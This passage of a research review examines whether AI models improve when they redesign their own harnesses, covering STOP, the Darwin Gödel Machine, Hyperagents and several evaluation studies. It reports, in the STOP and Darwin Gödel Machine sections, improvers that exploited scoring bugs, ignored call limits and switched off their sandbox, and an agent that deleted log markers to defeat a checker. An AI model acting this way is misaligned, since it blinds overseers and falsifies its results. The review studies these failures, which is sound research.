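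Reading more of the results was associated with smaller gains, and the designers asked for detailed traces only 16 times across 111 runs. This fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' experiment, where access to full traces helped a lot. But the association doesn't show that reading reduces gains, because a designer may read more when it is stuck.

The budget limited how often the target model could run but not how much computation the designer model could use for reasoning. Some of the difference between designer models may therefore come from how much computation they used.

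An earlier study by the same group, *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), found smaller differences. It compared three designers in one set-up, with GPT-4.1 mini as the target. The starting harnesses averaged 50% over five benchmarks. The average rose to 59% with Claude Opus 4.5, 57% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52% with GPT-5.2-Codex. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks that need tools, such as customer-service requests and factual questions. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science barely changed, even when the researchers raised the budget from 2 evaluations to 32.

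### Training a small model to be a designer

All these designers were general models that had not been trained specifically for the job. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with only 7 billion parameters, to design workflows. It writes each workflow as a Python function and can choose everything inside it, including the prompts and the number of calls.

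To collect training data, the researchers let the designer propose five workflows in each round. The system ran all five with GPT-4o mini as the target and continued from the best. A workflow earned a reward of 1 if it beat every earlier one, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. The training method, reward-weighted regression, then makes the successful proposals more likely. If $s_t$ is what the designer had read at step $t$, $a_t$ the analysis and workflow it wrote, and $r_t$ the reward, training adjusts the designer's weights $\theta$ to maximize

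$$\sum_t e^{\,r_t/0.4}\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the designer writes $a_t$. A workflow that beat all earlier ones counts about 12 times as much as one that brought no improvement, and one that beat only its predecessor counts 3.5 times as much.

Training on five benchmarks together took about one hour of computing on an H100, a chip used to train large models. Collecting the data cost another 10 to 20 US dollars per benchmark in fees for the target model. The results with GPT-4o mini as the target were:

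| Method and designer | Average of the five training benchmarks | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o | 63.7 | 39.6 | 90.8 |
| AFlow, GPT-4o | 66.8 | 42.0 | 92.1 |
| Weak-for-Strong, untrained designer | 70.3 | 39.8 | 92.7 |
| Weak-for-Strong, trained 7B model | 75.7 | 45.9 | 95.4 |

The scores come from held-out questions, and the designer never trained on GPQA or HumanEval. On each of those two benchmarks, it beat AFlow by only about five questions. On the training benchmarks, much of the lead comes from GSM Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers. The trained designer's workflow scored 76.6% there, and AFlow's scored 52.0%. The trained designer's workflow has the target write five Python programs and returns the most common result, which avoids arithmetic errors. Without GSM Hard, the lead over AFlow falls from 8.9 points to 5.0.

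The untrained designer also beat AFlow on average, so some of the advantage comes from the rest of the method. The paper isn't clear whether the untrained designer was the 7B model or GPT-4o. In separate tests on two mathematics benchmarks, Nie and colleagues report that the trained 7B model did better than both.

The same workflows, unchanged, also helped stronger models. On GSM Hard, they raised GPT-4o from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 53.8% to 78.2%. On MBPP, a set of programming exercises, the gains were 15.0 and 12.1 points. However, the baseline was a single plain call, while the MBPP workflow can test its programs and try again. These gains show that a small model can write a useful workflow for a much stronger one, but a person could have written the same simple loops.

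Nie and colleagues note that their target models were not the strongest at the time and that most of the benchmarks test question answering and reasoning. Long tasks with many tools may need a better designer. Other researchers have since trained separate designer models too. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a 7B model that learns to divide a problem among stronger models and write their instructions, and reports better results than more expensive systems. *FlowSteer* (2026) reports that its designer's workflows carry over to new target models without retraining.

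Skill at designing harnesses is therefore partly separate from general ability, and a developer can cheaply add it to a small model, so a cap on general ability would not necessarily limit that skill.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Lin and colleagues found that designers hardly differ, and Ursekar and colleagues found that they differ a lot. The experiments were unlike each other in almost every respect:

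| | Seven-designer comparison | Five-designer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer could edit | Skills, and on one benchmark also the prompt and memory | Nearly the whole codebase |
| Who ran the search | A fixed loop, with one update after each batch | The designer, which chose what to test and what to submit |
| Starting harness | No skills yet, but strong targets already passed 74% of software repairs | Deliberately basic, or not working at all |
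| Score | Average over the whole sequence of tasks | Final harness on held-out tasks |
| Designers | From Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 |

The scoring method explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Normalized gain makes differences look larger when the starting score is high, yet the gap on OfficeQA between Opus 5 and Terra is still 32 percentage points after conversion. The running average in the other study makes differences look smaller, because it includes early tasks that the target attempted before the designer had changed much. If a harness improves steadily from no gain to a gain of $G$, its average gain is about $G/2$, and the differences between designers are also halved. Doubling the largest difference, 3.1 points, to correct for this gives only about 6 points.

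The freedom to edit code is a more likely explanation. A skill file can hold only advice, and two designers who notice the same mistake will tend to give the same advice, as they did for the job log. A designer that can rewrite the program has many more ways to succeed or fail. In a test of VeRO on Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a bug that no skill file could have fixed, in the code that reads the target's tool calls. The bug had caused 11 of the 41 crashes and time-outs under the starting harness.

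VeRO also offers a partial test of this explanation. With Sonnet 4.5 as the designer, the average score rose from 50% to 54% when the designer could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings. GEPA, which changed only those parts, also reached 54%. When Sonnet 4.5 could change the whole harness, the score rose to 61%. If narrow edits can gain only about 4 points, one designer has little room to beat another. But the experiment used only one designer model, so it doesn't show that a weak designer would fall further behind once it could edit code.

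The MCP-Atlas results point weakly in the same direction. Lin and colleagues allowed more kinds of edit there than on their other benchmarks. Opus 4.6 was the best designer, and the other two Claude models followed in order of strength. But Qwen3-235B came last, behind much smaller models, so the pattern could be chance.

Who controls the search may also matter. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, results from a method called OEO showed that a sufficiently strong designer does better when it organizes the search itself than when it follows a fixed procedure. Lin and colleagues used a fixed procedure, which may have helped the weaker designers and held back the stronger ones.

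The choice of designers is a weaker explanation. The seven-designer study used models that solve from 3.6% to 74% of software repairs, so a strong effect of ability should have been visible. Still, perhaps only the newest models can make good use of a whole codebase, and Lin and colleagues tested none of the five models in the later comparison.

No study appears to have separated these explanations. Doing so would require testing weak and strong designers both with skills alone and with the whole codebase, while keeping the tasks, targets, budget and scoring the same.

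## When a fixed model redesigns its own harness

A designer model also works in a harness, and a better harness can make the same model a better designer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gained far more on OfficeQA when it worked in Codex than in OpenCode. A model that improves the harness it works in might therefore use it to write an even better one, without any change to its weights. This is the main reason to suspect that the gains could compound.

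### Three kinds of loop

Whether that can happen depends on which program the model edits. The designer's own harness, which I call the *designer program*, $D$, holds the designer's prompts, tools and notes, and its procedure for proposing changes. Let $M_D(H)$ be the harness that model $M$ writes when it works through $D$ and starts from harness $H$.

| What the loop changes | One round | What it might do for the bookkeeper |
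|---|---|---|
| The task harness | $H_{t+1} = M_D(H_t)$ | Add a note about decimal commas |
| The designer program | $D_{t+1} = M_{D_t}(D_t)$ | Add a rule to compare each failed month with a successful one before writing any note |
| One program that does both jobs | $P_{t+1} = M_{P_t}(P_t)$ | Make either change |

A model can be both designer and target without editing the designer program. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, GPT-5.4 filled both roles, but the loop changed only the task harness.

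### A rising score and a rising rate

A loop that edits itself does not necessarily improve faster with each round. Suppose a harness starts with a score of 40%, and three rounds of edits raise it to 50%, 56% and 59%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 6 and then to 3. A designer program that never changed could produce the same scores.

Shrinking gains don't prove that the designer program has stopped improving, either. Designers tend to fix the easiest faults first, so the program may be getting better while the remaining faults get harder. To find out, researchers have to give different versions of the program the same starting harness and the same number of attempts. If $G_k(D, H)$ is the average gain that $D$ achieves in $k$ attempts from $H$, an edit has made the program a better designer for that harness only if

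$$G_k(D_{t+1}, H) > G_k(D_t, H).$$

Even that is not yet acceleration. The table gives made-up gains, in percentage points, from the same starting harness:

| Version of the designer program | Never improves | Improves once | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one self-edit | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| After two self-edits | 10 | 15 | 23 |

A program that improves once works faster than before but doesn't keep getting faster. Its progress accelerates only if each edit makes later edits more productive. Even then, the gains may still add up to a finite total.

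### STOP: a program that improves programs

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) describe a system that edits only the designer program, which they call an improver. An improver takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, and returns a better version of the code. The first improver simply prompts the model for several new versions, scores them and returns the best.

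An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if something can score it. STOP scores an improver by how well it does on a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$. Each task consists of a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$, and the score is

$$\hat{u}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{(u,s) \in \mathcal{T}} u\big(M_D(s)\big).$$

The main test was a puzzle in which the program gets labeled ten-bit strings and has to predict the labels of new ones. A label is supposed to show whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong.

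With GPT-4, the average score on 50 unseen puzzles started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. An improver produced after four rounds also beat the original on five other problems not used in the search. The gains ranged from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on 3-SAT, where the program must satisfy a list of logical conditions. The new improvers mostly used well-known search methods. One kept the three best solutions so far, revised them, and adjusted the randomness of the model's proposals based on what had worked.

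Weaker models did badly. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%, and the average fell. The model's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. In some cases it wrote an improver that replaced random pieces of text. This did little damage to a short puzzle solution but ruined the longer code of the improver itself. The average fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, because most of its edits were small and harmless.

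These results seem to differ from those of Lin and colleagues, where even weak designers wrote useful skills. A bad skill file contains poor advice for the target, but a bug in an improver can spoil every later round. STOP also kept only one improver at a time, so it could not return to an earlier version.

The experiment doesn't show how much the self-editing contributed. Zelikman and colleagues compared STOP with a single unscored attempt at the puzzle (57.7%) and with repeated attempts to improve the solution (64.2%). Separating self-editing from extra search would require a baseline in which the original improver writes all the later ones, and neither of these does that. They also point out that a better improver of puzzle solutions may not be better at improving itself, and $\hat{u}$ measures only the first skill. One to three rounds are too few to tell whether the rise would have continued.

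Some improvers exploited faults in the scoring. One returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. Improvers that ignored the limit on model calls did better when nothing enforced it, so the search kept them. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, 42 of GPT-4's proposals switched off the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. When the code included an explicit warning, 46 did.

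### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of self-editing agents

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

Two related systems also edit their own code. Gödel Agent changes its code while it is running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Self-Improving Coding Agent, by Robeyns and colleagues, edits the code it uses to solve programming tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe its method as hill climbing, in which each step must bring an immediate gain. Their own system instead keeps weaker versions in an archive, because one may lead to a better agent later.

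The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent. It can run shell commands, and it can view or replace whole files. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children.
2. The parent model reads logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
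4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a later paper from an overlapping team, use a similar rule for choosing parents. If agent $i$ has score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the chance of picking it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \bar{\alpha})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

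where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the three best scores. Suppose that average is 0.50. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.40 and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to continue from the weaker agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits. It was also the target model on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the target was OpenAI's o3-mini.

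| Tasks solved | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks from the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used to select it, so part of its apparent gain came from selection. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% was not checked this way and is probably somewhat too high as well. Each agent was also tested on the benchmark it was not developed on, which gives a held-out result. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed there, but the agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

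The best SWE-bench agent can view and replace individual lines. It also makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose among the attempts. Its harness raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench tasks from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than the older model that wrote the harness had made.

### What the self-editing added

Zhang, Hu and colleagues separated self-editing from plain search by running a version in which the starting agent made every edit. It improved at first, then levelled off below the full system. They also ran a version without the archive, so each agent built on the latest working one. A single bad edit made later progress harder, and this version also ended below the full system. Both the archive and the self-editing therefore seem to matter.

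The advantage over a frozen designer suggests that some edits made the system better at editing itself. But much of that advantage could come from a single repair. For example, once an agent can change one line instead of replacing the whole file, it works better on all later edits. In the earlier table, such a system would be a program that improves once.

The search was still making progress late in the SWE-bench run. The line of agents leading to the best one includes a drop in score at round 56, so the best agent came after that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved the score further. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

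They also tried the system on a different fault. Agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a test program, when they had not. A checking program looked for these false claims using markers that real tool calls left in the log. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the checking program could no longer detect it. When an agent can edit code that its score depends on, the score may rise without the agent improving.

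### Hyperagents: editing the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that turns its test logs into a proposed feature. People wrote that procedure for programming tasks. The approach works as long as getting better at the tasks also makes the agent better at rewriting its own code, which isn't true of a task like judging research papers.

A *hyperagent* combines the task agent and the designer program, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the meta agent, in one program that can edit all of itself. They kept the archive but started with a minimal program. The first task agent makes a single model call, and the first meta agent's prompt is only an instruction to modify any part of the code. People still set the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

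On Polyglot, 80 rounds raised the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Two other domains, paper review and robotics, had separate test tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search task was to make the robot walk forward, and the test task was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The searches in these two domains ran for 100 rounds, and each method ran five times.

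| Median test score | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zero scores in paper review exaggerate the effect of self-editing, which appears to account for almost all of the gain. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing should score well above zero. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and the frozen meta agent probably failed to fix this in most runs. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from fixing a formatting error that a person could repair in minutes. After people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these domains,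 its scores did not differ significantly from those of Hyperagents.

### A direct test of the designer program

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured something close to $G_k$. They froze a meta agent, let it produce up to $k$ new task agents, and chose the best one on validation tasks. The improvement, or *imp@k*, is that agent's test score minus the test score of the starting task agent. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics and transferred either the whole program or one part of it to a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad problems.

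| Part transferred from earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence that a model with fixed weights can make itself a better designer. The meta agent had never worked on mathematics grading, yet it did far better than the original meta agent from the same starting point. In a similar test, agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0, so whatever they had learned about self-editing didn't transfer.

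The evolved meta agents kept a record of scores and wrote notes about what had worked. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was right about 63% of papers but rejected too many, version 64 was more balanced at 61%, and version 66 had dropped to 52%. It proposed combining the strengths of versions 55 and 64. Many hand-made designer programs, including AFlow's, have such records from the start, so some of the measured gain comes from adding what people already build in. In mathematics grading, the gain is also measured from a starting score of 0.0, which resulted from a formatting failure.

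In a longer experiment, the researchers let the whole program edit itself for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. The best agents reached a median of 0.640 with the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 with the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with a frozen meta agent. The better designer program reached about the same score sooner, but the extra rounds and further self-editing raised it only slightly.

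When the loop started from a good hand-made grader instead, 200 rounds raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The loop can improve on expert work, but the gain is much smaller than when it starts from a broken agent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Their transfer test compares the original meta agent with later ones, which can show that the meta agent improved but not that its improvements were getting larger. To show acceleration, they would have to measure imp@k at several stages of one run, using the same starting agent each time, and find growing differences between stages.

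### Recursive Harness Self-Improvement: fast gains that level off

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improves only the task harness and, despite the word "recursive" in its name, doesn't edit its designer program. The task harness is text in the prompt that describes a group of agents, the order in which they work and what each must pass on to the others. *Meta-Harness* is by a different team.

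In each round, the target model carries out the whole task. A judging model compares the result with the previous round's and records which is better. Another model call, the harness optimizer, reads the current harness and the history of judgments, then writes the next version of the harness. The optimizer's instructions never change. The process keeps no archive and produces only one new candidate per round, so the final score isn't inflated by picking the best of many.

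The 30 tasks are machine-learning projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which a language model wrote from job advertisements. The target models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, set to high reasoning effort. Lee, Xu and colleagues compared each one with the same model at higher settings but without the new harness. After two rounds, Sonnet 4.6 with the new harness won 20 of 30 comparisons against its maximum setting. If both versions were equally good and there were no ties, the version with the new harness would still win at least 20 about 5% of the time. Opus 4.7 overtook its higher settings after one round, and Opus 4.8 after two.

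The final harness for Opus 4.8 cost 60% less to run than the model's most expensive setting, which can start several agents at once. That figure excludes the earlier rounds, each of which requires a complete run of the task, so someone who needs only one result may save nothing.

Sonnet 4.6's gains levelled off after two to four rounds, and the model still didn't consistently match Opus 4.7. The harness text also stopped changing much. The similarity in meaning between successive versions, where 1 is identical, was 0.82 after the first edit, then 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.

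In these tests, each harness was specific to one project, and the researchers judged it on that same project, by the criteria that had guided the search, rather than on held-out tasks. The optimizer never saw the criteria, but it could infer some of them from the judgments. The results show that a model can quickly adapt its harness to a particular project, but not that it becomes better at adapting harnesses.

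### Loops that run during deployment

Newer systems try to select agents for their ability to improve instead of their current score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as guiding its search by a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can then count as a good parent if its descendants do well. This is closer to measuring the rate of improvement, but a clade can also do well because its first agent had faults that were easy to fix.

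*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites several systems from August to October 2026 that are claimed to be recursively self-improving, for coding agents, robots and other uses. It also cites a study of how to detect self-improving agents that tamper with their harnesses.

Most of the loops described here run before anyone uses the finished harness, but *Harness^2* (2026) describes one that runs during use. As the system works through a stream of new tasks, it refines a harness for each one and adds the reusable parts and lessons to the improver's own harness. It is not given the correct answers and never returns to a finished task. A loop like this would let a deployed model's improver harness change after every task, without a separate search that the developer could inspect first.

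## Whether the gains are new ability, better use or more attempts

A score can rise during a search because the model can now solve a wider range of tasks, which Kim and colleagues call *expansion*, or because it more often solves tasks it could already solve some of the time, which they call *elicitation*. It can also rise simply because the search made many attempts and kept the successes.

The distinction matters to anyone who assesses a model before release. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

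$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model's chance of success on each attempt, $p$, is 2%, 64 independent attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. A harness that raises $p$ to 50% seems to create a new ability when a user asks only once, but an assessor who made 64 attempts under the old harness would probably have seen that ability already. If $p$ is zero under the old harness, no number of attempts with it will reveal the ability.

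### Five attempts for every method

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested how much of the gain from harness search comes from repeated attempts. They object that earlier studies, including those of Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, never compared harness search with plain retries given the same budget. They also object to running the search on the same benchmark tasks used for the final scores.

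Their own test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. The target models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and all began with a harness that had only a shell tool. Four methods each got five attempts per task:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** gives the model a summary of its previous attempt before it tries again.
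- **Harness evolution** runs all the tasks under one harness, revises the harness and repeats. It uses the loop from Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that looks for ready-made harnesses in outside sources.
- **Harness scaling** keeps a separate harness for each task and revises it after each attempt.

The researchers ran everything once without the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work, and once with the tests available to show each method which attempts passed.

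| Average over three models | Without tests | With tests, final score | With tests, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt because GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The other two models each gained less than 2 points.

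When tests are available, parallel sampling scores 82.0% and harness evolution scores 69.7%, but this gap makes harness evolution look worse than it is. Parallel sampling counts a task as solved if any of its five attempts passes, so a user would need tests for every new task to get the same result. The 69.7% is the success rate of the finished harness, which could also run where no tests exist.

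The last column compares the methods more fairly because it counts any success in five attempts for each. Harness evolution still solved fewer tasks than five attempts under the original harness. Nearly all of the difference came from GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with evolution. So changing the harness between attempts did not clearly increase the number of tasks solved. Reading about the previous failure helped more, since sequential refinement solved the most tasks.

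A second experiment gave Opus 4.6 ten attempts at each task. With tests, harness scaling solved 94.4% of tasks at least once, sequential refinement 93.1% and parallel sampling 88.7%. The difference between the top two is about one task, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between harness revision and simple retries to chance.

### Fixes that suit only the search tasks

Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 held-out tasks. The average score on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Running ten rounds instead of five didn't help Opus 4.6. One held-out task is worth 2.9 points, so the experiment could miss a small improvement, but it doesn't support the larger gains that earlier studies measured on the same tasks they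 used for the search.

A change overfits when it helps with the tasks used in the search but not with others. Overfitting was easiest to see in harness scaling, where the designer often wrote the solution to a particular task into the prompt. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, the designer added facts about that dataset and the correct way to count. For a task about repairing a damaged database, it added the number of records that should be recovered.

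The edits from harness evolution were more general. The designer told the model to produce its output early and to copy fragile files before changing them, and it added code that stopped the model from finishing while a required file was missing. Wang and colleagues consider these edits reasonable, but a capable agent can work out most of this during a single attempt, so storing the advice saved time but fixed few failures. The hardest tasks kept failing, and the growing prompt may have cancelled some of the benefit.

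Terminal-Bench may leave so little to gain for two main reasons. The models already score well, so the remaining failures may come from the models themselves, and a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. It may also be that current models aren't good enough at revising a whole harness, or that their training already prepared them for this benchmark.

METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, found a similar lack of sensitivity when it compared hand-made harnesses. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial harnesses with METR's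 own, which it has not optimized for any one family of models.

With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain loop called ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for use with a human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended an unattended run by offering further help. Even so, a strong model that already has a decent general harness seems to gain little on these tasks from switching to one built by its own developer.

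### Large held-out gains from one repeated mistake

Other searches have produced large gains on held-out tasks. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also built on Agentic Harness Engineering. They ran the same three-round search for eight programming languages and three models, with each model as both designer and target. For each language, the search used 20 software repairs and the final test used 50 others.

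| Held-out repairs solved | Starting harness | Hand-made mini-SWE-agent | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, C++ | 12.9% | 61.9% | 87.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Java | 2.9% | 51.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Python | 75.0% | 72.6% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, C++ | 34.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, C++ | 22.9% | 27.6% | 27.1% |

Outside Python, Haiku 4.5 gained 24 to 80 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 15 to 31. No model gained anything in Python, and any gains by GPT-5 mini in other languages could be explained by chance.

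The scoring program explains much of this. After the model submits a repair, the program adds its own hidden tests to the code. If the model has edited the same test files, the changes conflict and the tests never run, so even a correct repair gets no credit. In the first C++ round with Haiku 4.5, these conflicts caused 16 of 18 failures. The designer added a rule against changing test files, and the score on the search tasks rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. In the next round, the designer added code that reminds the model to run the failing test before submitting, which raised the score to 72.5%.

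Across all languages and models, the new harnesses solved 256 held-out tasks more often than the starting harness did. In 81% of these cases, the model had edited a test file under the starting harness. In another 7%, its changes had prevented the tests from being built. Among these failures, Yang and colleagues found no case where the new harness enabled a repair the model couldn't have written otherwise. An edited test file might do no harm in ordinary use, and they acknowledge that part of the gain comes from learning how the benchmark scores answers.

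GPT-5 mini seldom made these mistakes. It mostly failed to find the faulty code or write a correct repair, and no general rule fixed that. It was also the weakest of the three models under mini-SWE-agent, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a better harness will help.

A designer doesn't need to be strong to notice a mistake that ruins most attempts. When DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired Go code, the search raised its score from 18.5% to 34.2% with the small GPT-OSS-20B as the designer, and to 35.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits the earlier finding that weak designers can write useful skills.

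The same loop failed to learn a fact that wasn't part of general good practice. Yang and colleagues changed the environment so that running the failing test produced an error and a message giving the remedy. A useful harness would have recorded the remedy, but the designer wrote its usual advice about checking work. Held-out scores fell slightly in both versions of the experiment, by amounts that could be due to chance.

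### More reliable answers with little new coverage

To separate expansion from elicitation, Kim and colleagues gave each harness up to 128 attempts per task. They used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the designer. They also ran a stronger system under the starting harness, which was either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning effort. The results on the 100 LawBench test cases show why the number of attempts matters:

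| LawBench | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimized harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness | 28.0% | 60% |

With one attempt, the small model with its new harness leads the large model by 16 points. The lead disappears at 11 attempts, and by 64 attempts the large model is 4 points ahead. A gap of four cases out of 100 is weak evidence that the large model has better coverage, but the small model's early lead has clearly gone.

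The small model had solved 53 cases at least once under the starting harness. With the optimized harness, it solved 49 of these and 7 new ones. More frequent success on the 49 shared cases accounts for 21 of the 25 points gained in accuracy. On Symptom2Disease, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.7%, while coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, fell from 95.8% to 94.8%. On USPTO-50k, coverage rose from 28% to 32%, but 68 of the 100 tasks remained unsolved after 64 attempts.

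Kim and colleagues then reused the text-classification harness on three new datasets, with labelled examples from each. The datasets cover figures in financial reports, emotions in online comments and requests from bank customers. On all three, coverage after 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than under the starting harness. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the datasets, but with two attempts, coverage was already higher under the starting harness.

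They found a likely cause in the harness code. When a dataset has at least 30 labels with short names, the harness chooses a prompt that allows several labels in one answer. That suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but the bank dataset requires exactly one label per answer. When a customer wrote that he needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave the correct label and a second one, so the scoring program rejected the answer.

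Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure between programming languages. A harness developed for one language helped with another in 18 of 20 pairings and kept 63% of the gain on average, but the JavaScript harness made TypeScript repairs worse. JavaScript code needs no type check, so the harness had no instruction to run one. TypeScript code can pass its tests and still fail the type check, and the benchmark requires it to pass both.

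### Questions that became answerable

HotpotQA gives the clearest example of expansion. One question required a fact from an encyclopedia article about the film producer George Litto. The starting harness searched twice, but its second search only repeated the original question. In 128 attempts, it never found the article or answered correctly. The optimized harness put a name from the first results into its second search. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

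Zero successes in 128 attempts does not alone prove that success was impossible, since a 2% success rate would still produce that result about 8% of the time. Here, though, the traces explain the failures. The model could read the article and answer the question, but the old harness never gave it the article.

Such cases were rare among the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues compared the hard tasks in HotpotQA and in AppWorld, where a model writes code to carry out requests in simulated phone apps. On HotpotQA the target was Qwen3-8B and the stronger system was Qwen3-32B. On AppWorld the target was GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, and the stronger system was the same model at high effort. Each range in the table covers two optimized harnesses.

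| Hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts | HotpotQA | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
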